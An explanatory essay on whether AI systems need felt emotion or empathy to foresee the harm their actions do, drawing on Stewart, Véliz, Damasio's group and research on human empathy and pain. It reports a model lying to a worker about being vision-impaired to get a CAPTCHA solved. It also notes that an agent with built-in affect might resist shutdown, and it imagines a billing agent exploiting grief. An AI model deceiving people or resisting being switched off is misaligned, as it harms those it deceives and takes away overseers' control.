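# Does an AI need emotion or empathy to foresee the effects of its actions?

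## What is the claim, and what does it mean to foresee the effects of an action?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now send messages, run software, handle money and steer machines, and any of these actions can hurt people. Avoiding harm depends partly on foreseeing an action's effects, and philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine without emotions can foresee those effects. Some writers hold that a system which has never felt pain, fear or love cannot grasp what its actions do to people, so no amount of intelligence would make it safe. Others reply that a system can predict effects from information, without feeling. Another worry is that a system could predict the harm correctly and go ahead anyway, because nothing in its design counts against doing so. The dispute bears on how engineers build these systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun,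 two of the researchers behind modern AI, have each proposed giving machines something like care or empathy for people.

### Stewart's argument

The boldest recent statement of the claim is William Stewart's *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024), published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025. Stewart, who has a doctorate in computer science, expects AI to overtake people at almost everything and to become self-aware before long, but he disputes that such machines would then be humanity's rightful successors. In a forum post of the same title introducing an early draft, he explained that he wanted a reason to avoid human extinction that went beyond people's preference for staying alive. The paper is therefore mainly about who deserves to lead, and its claim about foresight is a premise in that argument.

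The argument runs in six steps:

1. Humans have a central nervous system that ties their minds to the physical world in real time.
2. That system lets them feel pain, fear, joy and love throughout the body.
3. Only a being that has such feelings can fully appreciate what its actions do.
4. Only a being with that appreciation can develop ethical systems that are grounded in reality and last.
5. Nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system. It has to grow.
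6. AI systems will therefore never develop lasting ethics of their own, and nobody should trust them to lead.

Stewart contrasts the brain with the central nervous system, although anatomists count the brain as part of it, because he is interested in the link between mind and body. In his example, a frightened person's heart speeds up, the pupils widen and blood moves from the organs to the muscles, and these changes are part of the fear, whereas a program that emulates fear has only a variable with a new value. He argues that people likewise know murder is wrong because they can feel something of what the victim went through, and that no assignment of negative weights would amount to that knowledge. He draws on the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who holds that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it.

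Stewart's argument depends mostly on the step from feeling to appreciation, and his wording shifts at that step. In one passage he writes that humans can feel and therefore "fully understand the effects of our actions". Three sentences later, he writes that only feeling beings can "fully appreciate the consequences". A person can understand a drug's effects in the sense of correctly predicting that a dose will cause nausea in most patients within the hour. Appreciating those effects suggests a grasp of how much the nausea matters, and perhaps some reluctance to cause it. A machine without feelings that fails to understand effects will make mistaken predictions, which experimenters can look for, but one that fails only to appreciate them may predict flawlessly.

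Stewart concedes much of the predictive version of the claim. He imagines a friend who says she is over a loss while her eyes and voice show that she is not. A sensitive person would notice, and Stewart grants that AI systems will probably someday be able to read even the smallest signs of emotional pain too. He thinks they still won't feel a pang in response. The concession does not cover everything, because recognizing distress that is already there is easier than predicting the distress an action would cause next week. But Stewart gives no reason why a machine that could do the first could not, in principle, do the second, and it is hard to see one.

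One of Stewart's own cases supports the same point. He retells a test that OpenAI reported in 2023, in which an AI system needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the system answered that it was a person with a vision impairment. Stewart cites this as behaviour without embarrassment or regret, which it may be, but the system also predicted the worker's reaction successfully. The lie would make no sense without some estimate of how the worker would take the truth. Stewart also compares AI to human psychopaths, and a psychopath who wins a victim's trust and then exploits it has likewise predicted the victim's behaviour fairly well.

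Setting prediction aside leaves the claims that a machine without feelings would not grasp how bad a harm is, and that it would have no dependable motive to avoid it. Stewart supports the claim about motive with a separate argument about stability. He says an AI system that behaved lovingly because it had calculated that loving behavior was advantageous could reverse itself in a single processing cycle, whereas evolution has encoded human ethical impulses in DNA. This contrast is less sharp than his argument needs, because he acknowledges that people under stress often fall back on looking after themselves, and because psychopaths also have human DNA and a central nervous system.

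The claim that nobody can build a central nervous system rests on its complexity. Stewart cites an estimate that a single nerve terminal contains about 1,000 distinct proteins, whose possible interactions would take some 2,000 years to work out. He supposes that duplicating the evolution of human moral feeling would take an analogue computer at least as large as the solar system, running for several hundred million years, but he gives no calculation for this. Even if he were right, it would show how hard it is to copy a human being molecule by molecule, which settles the question only if nothing less than such a copy would be enough.

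### A remedy that engineers could build

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes the neurologist Antonio Damasio, think something short of a copy would be enough. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, a paper in *Science Robotics*, they argue that artificial agents need empathy to avoid harmful and irreversible decisions. They object that the empathy researchers have so far tried to build covers working out what people feel and displaying a suitable response, but leaves out affect, the side of empathy in which another's state changes one's own. They argue that an agent without affect will tend towards "sociopathic" behaviour. They propose an agent that is itself vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for it.

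Park and Whang (2022), in *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, reviewed the research on social robots and defined a robot's empathy as recognising a person's emotional state, thoughts and situation, and responding in ways that elicit a positive perception. A robot could meet that definition without having any stake in how the person fares.

This position is more modest than Stewart's because it does not require biology or claim that a machine without affect must predict badly. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Margaret Crable's January 2026 report on the work for the University of Southern California, Damasio said that decoding what others feel is not enough, and that an empathic AI must plan as if harm to others were happening to itself. This requirement concerns what the system does with its predictions. The position is as strong as Stewart's in another respect, because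 the 2023 paper calls vulnerable, fully empathic AI *necessary* for preventing sociopathic robots.

The comparison of AIs with sociopaths and psychopaths is now common enough to have attracted criticism. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* examines how far the comparison holds. It also discusses a related claim, that only a robot with emotions would be a full moral agent, responsible for the harm it causes. Responsibility is separate from foresight. Even if a court decided that no machine can be blamed for anything, people would still want to know whether a machine could foresee the effects of its actions.

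### The vocabulary

Much of the disagreement turns on words that different authors use for different things, so it helps to fix them.

*Affect* covers states that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as pain, fear, pleasure and moods. *Felt affect* is affect that someone consciously experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. *Functional affect* is an internal state that steers behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not anyone feels anything. A robot that drops its other tasks and heads for the charger as its battery drains has a crude functional counterpart of hunger, but we need not suppose that it suffers. *Sentience* is the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. It differs from self-awareness, which Stewart expects machines to acquire without ever being able to feel.

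Stewart's argument concerns felt affect, while the other camp's vulnerable agents seem to need only functional affect. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same circle, describes affect in terms an engineer could program. An agent has *integrity* as long as it can avoid states from which it could never recover. Changes in its predicted integrity form the basis of affect, which is bad when the outlook worsens and good when it improves. The paper acknowledges that an agent built this way might resist being switched off.

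*Cognitive empathy* means working out what another being thinks or feels. *Affective empathy* means having one's own state change to match or respond to what another feels. In the simulations of *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent with cognitive empathy can observe its partner's internal state, while an agent with affective empathy has its own state affected by its partner's. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) sets out to build helpful agents with cognitive empathy alone, by giving them a formal representation of a person's beliefs and feelings to reason with.

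*Compassion* is concern for another's welfare that moves one to help, without necessarily sharing the feeling. Some authors treat it as part of empathy. *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), for example, lists emotional, cognitive and compassionate empathy as three levels of empathy. Separating the two is more useful here, since a paramedic can be concerned for a screaming patient without sharing the patient's distress. *Computer says "No"* (2022) takes up the psychologist Paul Bloom's case for "rational compassion" and suggests it as a better model for conversational AI than human empathy, partly because people also use empathy to work out what will hurt someone.

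A *language model* is a program that developers train on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. With further training, it becomes an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and follows instructions.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Many such systems also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

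An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, as opposed to one that only answers questions. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2025) describe its parts as sensors that register something about the surroundings, a policy that maps this input to an action, and actuators that carry out the action. The sensors and actuators can be minimal. An office assistant's sensors may be a database and an inbox, its policy a language model, and its only actuator a permission to send email.

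### One letter, five abilities

Suppose a children's clinic uses an agent of this sort to collect overdue bills. One account is sixty days late. The agent drafts its usual final notice, which gives seven days to pay before the clinic passes the debt to a collection agency. The child on the account died at the clinic two weeks ago, and the message will go to the parents.

Asking whether the agent can "foresee the effects" of sending it conflates at least four abilities, plus a fifth that is not foresight.

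*Predicting events* means saying what will happen and to whom. The email will arrive within seconds, and one of the parents will probably open it the same evening. They may pay, complain, or give the letter to a local newspaper. An agent can fail to predict events simply because it lacks information, for instance if the record of the death is in a medical database that the billing software cannot open. A capacity for grief would not help with that, and a compassionate clerk with the same information would send the same letter.

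*Predicting feelings* means saying how those affected will feel and react. If the agent has the record, it should expect shock and anger, and perhaps the particular hurt of seeing a failed treatment listed on an invoice. This is cognitive empathy applied to the future. The oldest part of the dispute is whether a predictor must feel something similar itself. In the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, seven responses (8.3 per cent) were requests for robots that have no feelings of their own but understand people's physical and mental states. One respondent did not expect a robot to feel pain but wanted it to understand how pain shows itself and what follows from it. These responses show that some people outside the field readily make the distinction, though not that such a robot is possible.

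*Noticing what matters* means picking out the effects worth considering from the countless effects any action has. The letter will also add an entry to a server log, use a little electricity and shift the clinic's monthly average for days outstanding. The agent needs an amount, a due date and an address to draft the letter, and the date of death is one more field among hundreds. An agent might predict very well how bereaved parents would take a final notice if somebody asked, and still send one because the question never came up during the task.

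The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, characterises sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and to respond to them appropriately. Here we need to separate detecting from responding, because an agent might detect an ethically relevant feature, such as a death, and respond to it badly.

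*Weighing* means grasping how good or bad an effect is. The agent may have noticed the death and predicted that the parents will be upset, but assumed they will be no more upset than other people who get a final notice, most of whom are annoyed for an afternoon. It has then misjudged how bad the effect is. Stewart's word "appreciate" fits this part of foresight best. His view implies that a being that has never suffered can't judge for itself how bad the parents' evening will be, and can at most copy the rankings that people have written down.

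*Caring* means being moved by an effect to act or refrain. An agent could correctly predict the events and the feelings, recognize that the death is relevant and grave, and still send the letter. Its accurate foresight might even lead it to send the letter sooner, because grieving families may want a painful matter closed, and an agent that measures success only by money recovered could treat their grief as a reason to expect prompt payment. *Computer says "No"* describes this darker use of empathy by a cruel person, whose role the software takes here.

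### Why the letter alone cannot show what failed

A little arithmetic makes the separation exact. Say that an agent scores each possible action *a* by adding up over the outcomes *o* that it considers:

score(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × [G(*o*) − λ × H(*o*)]

P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action. G is how far the outcome serves the agent's task, H is the agent's estimate of the harm to the people affected, and λ (lambda) is how much that harm counts in the agent's choice. Predicting events gives P, and noticing determines which outcomes are included in the sum. Predicting feelings provides the information needed to estimate H, weighing determines how large H is, and caring is λ. The formula is meant to organize the argument, not to describe a mechanism, since few real systems compute such a sum explicitly and a language model does not store these quantities under separate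 labels.

Invented numbers can illustrate the clinic example. The debt is 400 dollars. A blunt notice now has a 60 per cent chance of recovering it, for an expected 240 dollars. Waiting two months and writing gently has a 50 per cent chance, for an expected 200. On the same scale, the blunt notice does 1,000 of harm to these parents and waiting does none. With λ at 1, the notice scores 240 − 1,000 = −760 and waiting scores 200, so the agent waits. A failure in any one of three parts would make it send the notice instead. If the agent never considers the parents' grief, the notice scores 240. If it considers the grief but puts the harm at 20, as for an ordinary debtor, the notice scores 220. If it puts the harm at the full 1,000 but λ is zero, the notice scores 240.

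The parents receive the same email in all three cases. To find out why an AI system did harm, we therefore have to examine what it had predicted and what it did with the prediction. The fixes also differ. A prompt to check for recent deaths would fix the failure of noticing but would not change an agent with λ at zero, which would see the date and send the email anyway.

Caring, in the sense used here, means only being moved to act or refrain. Stewart would object to letting a number stand for it, since he writes that love is not "a numerical increase in the weighting of love variables". He may be right about love, but what matters to the parents that evening is whether the letter comes. It is fair to ask whether a number alone could keep moving an AI to act or refrain under pressure, in situations its designers never imagined, but that is a different question from whether the AI feels anything.

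### Necessary, sufficient, useful

The claim can also vary in strength. Affect is *necessary* for an ability if nothing can have the ability without it, so one clear case of the ability without affect would refute a claim of necessity. Affect is *sufficient* if having it guarantees the ability. It is *useful* if it makes the ability more likely, or quicker or easier to acquire. Stewart and the 2023 *Science Robotics* paper both claim that affect is necessary, though they refer to different kinds of affect. *Artificial consciousness* describes a line of research with another hypothesis of necessity, that a robot can behave ethically towards people only if it can empathise with them.

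Hardly anyone claims that emotion or empathy is enough to foresee the effects of an action. The clerk who cannot see the medical database does not know that the child has died, however warm she is. Evidence that emotion is useful does not show that it is necessary. Much of the evidence in this field concerns people, and if it shows that they rely on feeling when they judge consequences, it leaves open whether there is another way to do it. One clerk may hold the letter back because the thought of it turns her stomach, and another because the clinic's manual forbids billing a family within ninety days of a death. Both clerks spare the parents equally, so in this one case a feeling at the moment of decision was not necessary.

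Defenders of affect can reasonably reply that somebody had to write the manual. Whoever wrote the ninety-day rule had probably imagined being those parents, so the clerk may be relying on another person's feeling. Manuals also can't cover every case. Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist who works with Damasio's group, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated will also be able to do harmful things nobody anticipated. To succeed, the necessity claim would have to hold in those unanticipated cases, and for a system that has taken in most of what people have written about grief, debt and one another.

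## Do people have to feel what others feel in order to predict it?

Since the 1980s, philosophers and psychologists have debated how people generally predict one another. One view is that they use their own feelings as a guide, as whoever wrote the clinic's ninety-day rule may have done. The other is that they rely on general knowledge about people, which someone could in principle have without the feelings. The debate matters for machines because the claim that a machine must feel in order to predict feelings is usually based on a view of how humans predict them.

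### Two accounts of how people read minds

According to *simulation theory*, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in separate versions, people predict others by using their own minds as a model. Suppose a clerk wants to predict how the parents will take the final notice. On Goldman's version, she first pretends that her own child has died, that she trusted the clinic, and that an email from the clinic has just arrived. She then lets her own emotional and decision-making systems respond as if this were true, while holding back the actions that would normally follow. She feels something like shock and then anger. Finally, she attributes that response to the parents, adjusting for any differences she knows of between them and herself. She doesn't need to know any laws of grief, just as an engineer can learn how a wing behaves by testing a scale model in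 a wind tunnel, without solving the equations for the airflow.

Heal argued only that to predict what someone will conclude, we have to think through the same subject matter ourselves. She did not extend that argument to every kind of feeling. Goldman went further on emotion. He pointed to brain-damaged patients who no longer felt a particular emotion normally, such as disgust, and who were also poor at recognising it in other people's faces. This is what we would expect if people use their own emotional machinery to recognise emotions in others. *Fading boundaries between the physical and the social world* describes a bodily version of the idea, in which people copy another person's expression and then feel some of the emotion themselves. In one experiment it cites, participants tensed the muscles that make a sad, frightened or angry face, believing that the study was about the two halves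 of the brain. They reported feeling more of whichever emotion they were imitating.

The rival account is *theory theory*, whose best-known defenders are the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman. They hold that people have something like a scientific theory of the mind, made up of generalisations about how situations, beliefs, desires and feelings are connected, and that children build and revise this theory in response to evidence. On this account, the clerk knows that bereaved people often take routine demands as insults, and she applies that knowledge to the parents, though she may never have put it into words.

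An experiment by Gopnik and Janet Astington is hard for simulation theory to explain. They showed young children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, closed it again, and asked what the children had thought was in it before they looked. Many three-year-olds said pencils. They made much the same mistake when asked what another child, who had not seen inside, would think was in the box. If children understood other minds by consulting their own, they should have found it easier to report their own belief from a minute ago than to predict another child's.

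On a strict reading of simulation theory, a predictor without emotions is poorly equipped to predict what people will feel. It can represent the fact that a child has died, but nothing in it responds to that fact as a parent would. Theory theory implies no such handicap, because the predictor only has to know about emotions, and it can learn the right generalisations about them if it has enough evidence.

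Both implications are weaker than they look, because a machine need not work as people do. Many researchers, including Goldman, also accept that people combine the two methods. Simulation requires only a process that responds to a situation as the other person's emotions would. Functional affect or a sufficiently detailed model of other people's emotional responses might do this.

The two accounts lead to different predictions about people. If people predict others' feelings by feeling them too, then those who have never had a certain feeling should be bad at predicting it in others, and those who try harder to imagine themselves in another's place should become more accurate.

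### People who have never felt pain

Some people grow up without physical pain because they were born with *congenital insensitivity to pain*, a rare disorder of the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. Children with the disorder can injure themselves badly without noticing. The disorder provides a natural experiment on whether someone must have felt pain to judge it in others.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared people with congenital insensitivity to pain with a control group who felt pain normally. The blogger Neurocritic, working from the full paper, reports in *Misery and Empathy* (2006) that none of the twelve patients winced at or pulled away from prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure or heat of 50 degrees Celsius. Both groups made three kinds of judgement.

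One task was a questionnaire about situations such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. Participants rated the pain from 1 to 10, for themselves and for other people, and the patients' ratings for other people did not differ from the controls'. In another task, participants inferred pain from facial expressions, and the two groups' results were again very similar. The third used video clips of accidents, such as a boxer spraining his ankle and a woman falling on a treadmill, in which viewers could neither see the victim's face nor hear a cry. The patients rated the pain in these clips significantly lower than the controls did. Their ratings also varied more, and the clips upset them less.

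The patients had to judge how much an event hurts in both the questionnaire and the videos, but they did well only on the questionnaire. Anyone who has grown up hearing people complain about dentists knows that drilling a tooth without a painkiller is bad. Nobody has told the patients how much one particular landing on one particular ankle hurts, so they have to estimate it from how it looks, and having had sprains of one's own apparently helps with that. Simulation theorists can cite this as evidence for their view. But a theory theorist can reply that someone who has never felt pain has also had far fewer chances to learn which bodily events hurt and by how much, so the patients may have done badly on the videos because they had less to learn from.

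Foreseeing the effects of an action resembles the video task in that the harm has not happened yet, so there is no facial expression to read. How much this matters probably depends on the kind of agent. An agent that drafts letters deals mostly with events that people have described in words, often along with how they felt. A robot deciding whether to swing a heavy door shut near somebody's hand is in a situation closer to that of the patients watching the boxer.

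Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy also gave higher pain ratings, but the controls showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people don't need a normal experience of pain to perceive other people's pain or empathise with it, though without that experience they may greatly underestimate the pain when emotional cues are missing. With only twelve patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference on the questionnaire or the faces, so the finding that the groups "did not differ" on these is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even so, the study did detect the patients' underestimation of pain in the videos.

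In 2009, Danziger and two other colleagues followed this up with a brain-imaging study of thirteen patients and thirteen controls (summarised in Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). Participants watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Two regions associated with pain, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Danziger told Science News, in *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, that his team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups". The patients had no pain of their own to replay, so the activity in those regions can't simply be a replay of the observer's pain. The researchers suggested that it reflects the unpleasant emotional significance of what the person sees.

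However, more activity in the two pain-associated regions went with more bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. Higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective, but only in the patients. Danziger described the patients' route to empathy as "far from automatic" and thought they might be relating the injuries to emotional pain they had felt themselves.

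If he is right, the patients lacked one feeling and used others in its place, so they are a poor stand-in for a machine with no feelings. *Pain suffering and the self* supports this point, noting that people with this condition feel distress when they look at images of injured bodies. Not all of them find the substitution easy. In an interview for Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a man called Paul said that he has a hard time showing empathy to someone in pain because he has never felt it. Even if he could never fully understand pain, he may still be able to rate it correctly.

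People who feel pain normally also misjudge other people's pain. In some surveys, the worse patients' pain was, the more their doctors underestimated it, according to *La santé en librairie*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin of a book by Danziger. In the same newspaper, *Comment peut-on comprendre une douleur que l’on a jamais éprouvée ?* reports him as saying that we are all more or less congenitally insensitive to other people's pain when we can see no grimace or injury. He therefore thinks that treating chronic pain takes a deliberate effort of imagination and abstraction.

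### Putting oneself in someone else's shoes

Most people believe they can read someone better by imagining themselves in that person's position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people how being told to do this would affect accuracy on one of eight tests. About 68 per cent expected it to help and 16 per cent expected it to hurt. The psychologists then tested its actual effect in 25 experiments.

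In the first fifteen experiments, participants looked at strangers and tried to name the emotion in a face or posture, tell real smiles from fake ones, or detect lies. The experimenters told one group to put themselves in the other person's shoes "as if you were that person" and gave a control group no special instructions. The next nine experiments used participants who had more information about each other, including friends and spouses who predicted each other's preferences. Across all 25, the instruction lowered accuracy by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. Participants did follow the instruction: in the first fifteen experiments, they reported trying harder to see things from the other person's side. They also became somewhat less likely to assume that others saw things as they did, but the guesses they made instead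 were no more accurate.

Some of the experiments included instructions closer to affective empathy. Telling participants to empathise with the person in each photograph, or to mimic that person's expression, did not improve their accuracy. Participants told to consult their own feelings did significantly worse than the control group.

The last experiment studied couples who had been together for an average of ten years. One partner predicted the other's answers to twenty opinion questions. Some predictors could first ask their partner about all or half of the questions.

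| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had got right |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (even-numbered) | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (odd-numbered) | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The drop from 4.9 to 4.0 is too small to be statistically reliable. However, the partners who used their imagination did significantly worse than the control group on another measure, the average distance between their guesses and the true answers. Unsurprisingly, asking people for their answers helped their partners predict those answers, but the gain did not extend to questions the couple had not discussed. More strikingly, the predictors knew little about their own accuracy. Those who had asked about everything were hardly more confident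 than those who had only used their imagination.

These results count against the advice to imagine harder, but they are weaker evidence against simulation theory. The control groups were also predicting other people's minds, and may well have been simulating without being told to. Eyal and colleagues also allow that taking someone's perspective can bring to mind knowledge a person would otherwise have overlooked, such as what a politician knows about voters' wants. In the clinic example, imagining the parents might help a clerk notice that they matter without helping her predict what they will feel. The review *Through a looking glass darkly* says that taking perspective or paying closer attention to behaviour probably improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and recommends asking the person where possible.

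Asking the person is often impossible before the event, but someone else may already have been through it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested how useful that other person's report is. According to Time magazine, each woman in the study was given one of two kinds of information before a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, home town and favourite film. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy her own date, and those who saw only the rating predicted more accurately. The sample was just 25, but a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted their reactions to an evaluation by a peer, had the same result. Both the participants and independent judges wrongly believed that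 information about the event would be more useful than another person's report.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert advised that knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. According to a National Science Foundation record of the follow-up work, the results held in a Korean sample, and people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', though the two were equally useful.

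The women predicted their own feelings more accurately from someone else's rating than by simulation, even though simulation should work best when people are simulating themselves. Relying on other people's reports has limits. The events tested here, a date and a peer evaluation, were mild. A report misleads when people react differently to the same event, and no report exists for an event nobody has lived through.

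General knowledge can correct imagination too. People asked to imagine life with a serious illness or disability tend to expect more lasting misery than those who live with it report. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe research in which exercises that drew people's attention to how patients adapt reduced the error. People had apparently imagined the loss without imagining adapting to it, and a generalisation about adaptation, the kind of knowledge theory theorists have in mind, supplied what was missing.

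### When the observer's own feelings mislead

People may still use their own feelings when they predict what others will feel. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* describes an experiment in which a woman lay in a scanner and saw a symbol on a screen whenever her partner was receiving a painful stimulus. Some of the brain areas that had responded to her own pain also responded when the symbol indicated his. Activity in the same region does not prove that the same nerve cells are active, and the pain-insensitive patients are another reason for caution. Rütgen and colleagues (2015) provide more direct evidence in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*. People who were given a dummy painkiller felt less pain themselves and also attributed less pain to someone else.

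Simulation theorists can fairly cite the placebo result as a sign that people use their own pain to judge another's. The result also shows a weakness in this method, because the pill changed the observer's estimate even though it had no effect on the other person's pain.

Such errors belong to a wider family that the economist and psychologist George Loewenstein named *hot-cold empathy gaps*, in which a person in one emotional or bodily state fails to appreciate how someone in a different state will feel and act. People also make this error about themselves, as when a shopper who has just eaten buys too little food for the week. In a 2003 study, Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised, and were therefore thirstier, were more likely than those about to start to say that thirst would trouble the hikers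 more than hunger.

The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used prediction errors to argue against simulation theory. They reasoned that if people predicted others' reactions by running their own emotional system on the other person's situation, they should get the quirks of that system right, because they share them. Simulation theorists answer that the system may run properly on a bad input, since a person who isn't thirsty can't fully pretend to be. A machine that is never thirsty could not make this mistake in the way people do, although it might learn the mistake from the writing of people who were comfortable when they described other people's hardship.

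Having gone through the same thing sometimes widens the gap. Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported in 2015 that people who had got through a hardship could be harsher on someone who was failing to cope with it than people who had never faced it. In one of their studies, people taking part in an icy plunge read about a man who had backed out at the last moment. Those who had already been in the water felt less compassion for him than those still waiting their turn. The researchers found similar results among people who had been unemployed and people who had been bullied. But when a bullied teenager in a story was coping well, readers who had been bullied felt more compassion for him than other readers did.

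Ruttan and her colleagues explained this as an empathy gap across time. People remember that they managed, but their memory of how hard it was fades, so another person's failure looks like weakness. The study measured compassion and judgement, and did not test whether the survivors predicted anyone's distress less accurately. If the explanation is right, though, it counts against the idea that people reliably remember what they have felt. A manager at the clinic who once paid off a debt while mourning a parent might find it harder than others would to see why this family can't.

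### Where feeling improves accuracy

Simulation can work better than the shoes experiments suggest. Eyal and colleagues themselves describe a study in which participants guessed another person's emotional reactions to a series of evocative pictures. Participants who saw the same pictures were far more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face. They most likely noticed their own reactions and assumed that the other person's were similar, as simulation theory says people do. Simulation works when the observer is in much the same situation as the other person and reacts to it in much the same way.

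Affective empathy can help as well. In 2008 the psychologists Jamil Zaki, Niall Bolger and Kevin Ochsner filmed people talking about emotional events in their lives and asked them to rate, moment by moment, how they had felt while talking. Other people watched the films and rated the speakers' feelings. Watchers who described themselves as high in affective empathy were more accurate, but only when the speaker was emotionally expressive. Perhaps sharing a feeling helps only once the other person shows it, and people can't show how an action made them feel before it happens.

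*Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* (Glenn, Poole and Oulton, 2020) found something similar with 128 students. Each student rated twelve pictures, which showed four adults in no pain, medium pain and high pain. The researchers also measured the students' empathy, emotional intelligence, sensory sensitivity and tendency to catastrophise about pain, and only empathy correlated with accurate ratings. This correlation might mean that sharing a feeling gives people information about it, or only that people who care about others look at them more carefully, which a machine could be made to do without sharing their feelings.

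Someone who thinks prediction requires feeling can answer nearly all of this evidence by pointing out that every participant had felt something. The people who could not feel pain had been sad and frightened, and the couples who did worse when they tried to imagine each other had ten years of shared emotional life. Even a person who applies a learned generalisation about grief may understand the word "grief" partly through her own losses. The experiments compare more feeling with less, or one way of using it with another, but none tests a being with no feelings.

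The reply is correct about the participants, but it is weaker against the speed-date result. A woman who knew only that someone else had rated the date 82 could do well by writing down a number near 82. A program that copied the earlier rating would presumably have done about as well, without any idea of what enjoyment is like. Someone had to feel the enjoyment and report it, but that person did not have to be the predictor. It is therefore hard to maintain that every prediction of a feeling requires affect in the predictor. A defender can still argue that affect is necessary in situations nobody has been through and reported, where a predictor has to work from cases that are only partly alike. People do this with some mixture of feeling and general knowledge, and experiments on people cannot easily remove the feeling to test how well they could predict from knowledge alone.

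## Does knowing how bad a harm is require having felt it?

If a being had no feelings at all, the hardest part of foresight might be judging how bad an effect is. Suppose the clinic's billing agent correctly predicts that the bereaved parents will cry, sleep badly and never return to the clinic. Someone could still doubt that the agent knows how bad their evening will be, because nothing has ever been bad for the agent itself.

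### Véliz's argument

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, turns this doubt into the argument on which Stewart draws. Her title adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which a *zombie* is an exact physical copy of a person that behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, without ever feeling pain, guilt or empathy. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of their work, such as selecting job candidates. Her case that neither can be a moral agent runs roughly as follows:

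1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and can answer for what it does.
2. To act for the reason that something would hurt someone, an agent has to understand what it means to inflict pain.
3. Understanding what it means to inflict pain requires experiential knowledge of pain.
4. A being that feels nothing also cannot value anything, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
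6. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents, and responsibility for the harm they do belongs to the people who design, commission and supervise them.

In one of Véliz's examples, a person asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the person's reason, since it has never felt pain. She says an AI that feels nothing could at most have "values" in the sense of items on a list, each perhaps with a numerical weight. The harm estimate H in the clinic formula is a number of this kind.

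Véliz argues that some sense of pleasure and pain is enough to empathise with a person suffering a harm we have never felt. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can empathise with a woman in labour. This sense serves as an "internal moral lab". Before we act, we imagine the consequences and flinch as we remember what bodily pain is like, and that flinch motivates us.

The lab therefore provides both an estimate of how bad a harm would be and a motive to avoid it. Véliz calls her view Humean because of the motive, since David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some passion. Even if he was right, a being with no motive to avoid a harm might still estimate accurately how bad it would be. Only Premise 3 bears on weighing harms.

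Véliz considers the functionalist objection that a machine is a moral agent if it responds to moral reasons, minimises harm and corrects itself after criticism, whether or not it feels anything. She replies that engineers may never build such a machine, because nobody can write morality down as a set of rules, and a machine that works from instructions can only follow proxies for moral reasons. If a programmer tells a robot not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, the robot will not vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the robot may still fail in another case nobody foresaw. Véliz is more worried that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people responsible for them escape blame.

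Another objection is that advanced AI systems will develop something like drives. Véliz thinks the word "drives" is misleading, because a machine does not feel a programmed subgoal the way a person feels hunger. A final objection is that algorithms fall short only because they are not yet intelligent enough. She answers that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that psychopaths can be intelligent without appreciating morality.

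Of all these replies, only the vaccination example describes a machine making a mistake about harm, and the robot makes it because its programmer gave it a poor description of suffering. A system that knew why the child was crying, how long it would last and what measles does would not make that mistake. Feelings can mislead in much the same way, as when a father flinches at the needle and cancels the appointment because his internal lab gave him the wrong answer. Véliz is right that any description might fail in an unfamiliar case. Experimenters can test whether the description used by a system that feels no pain fails sooner than the judgement of a person who has feelings.

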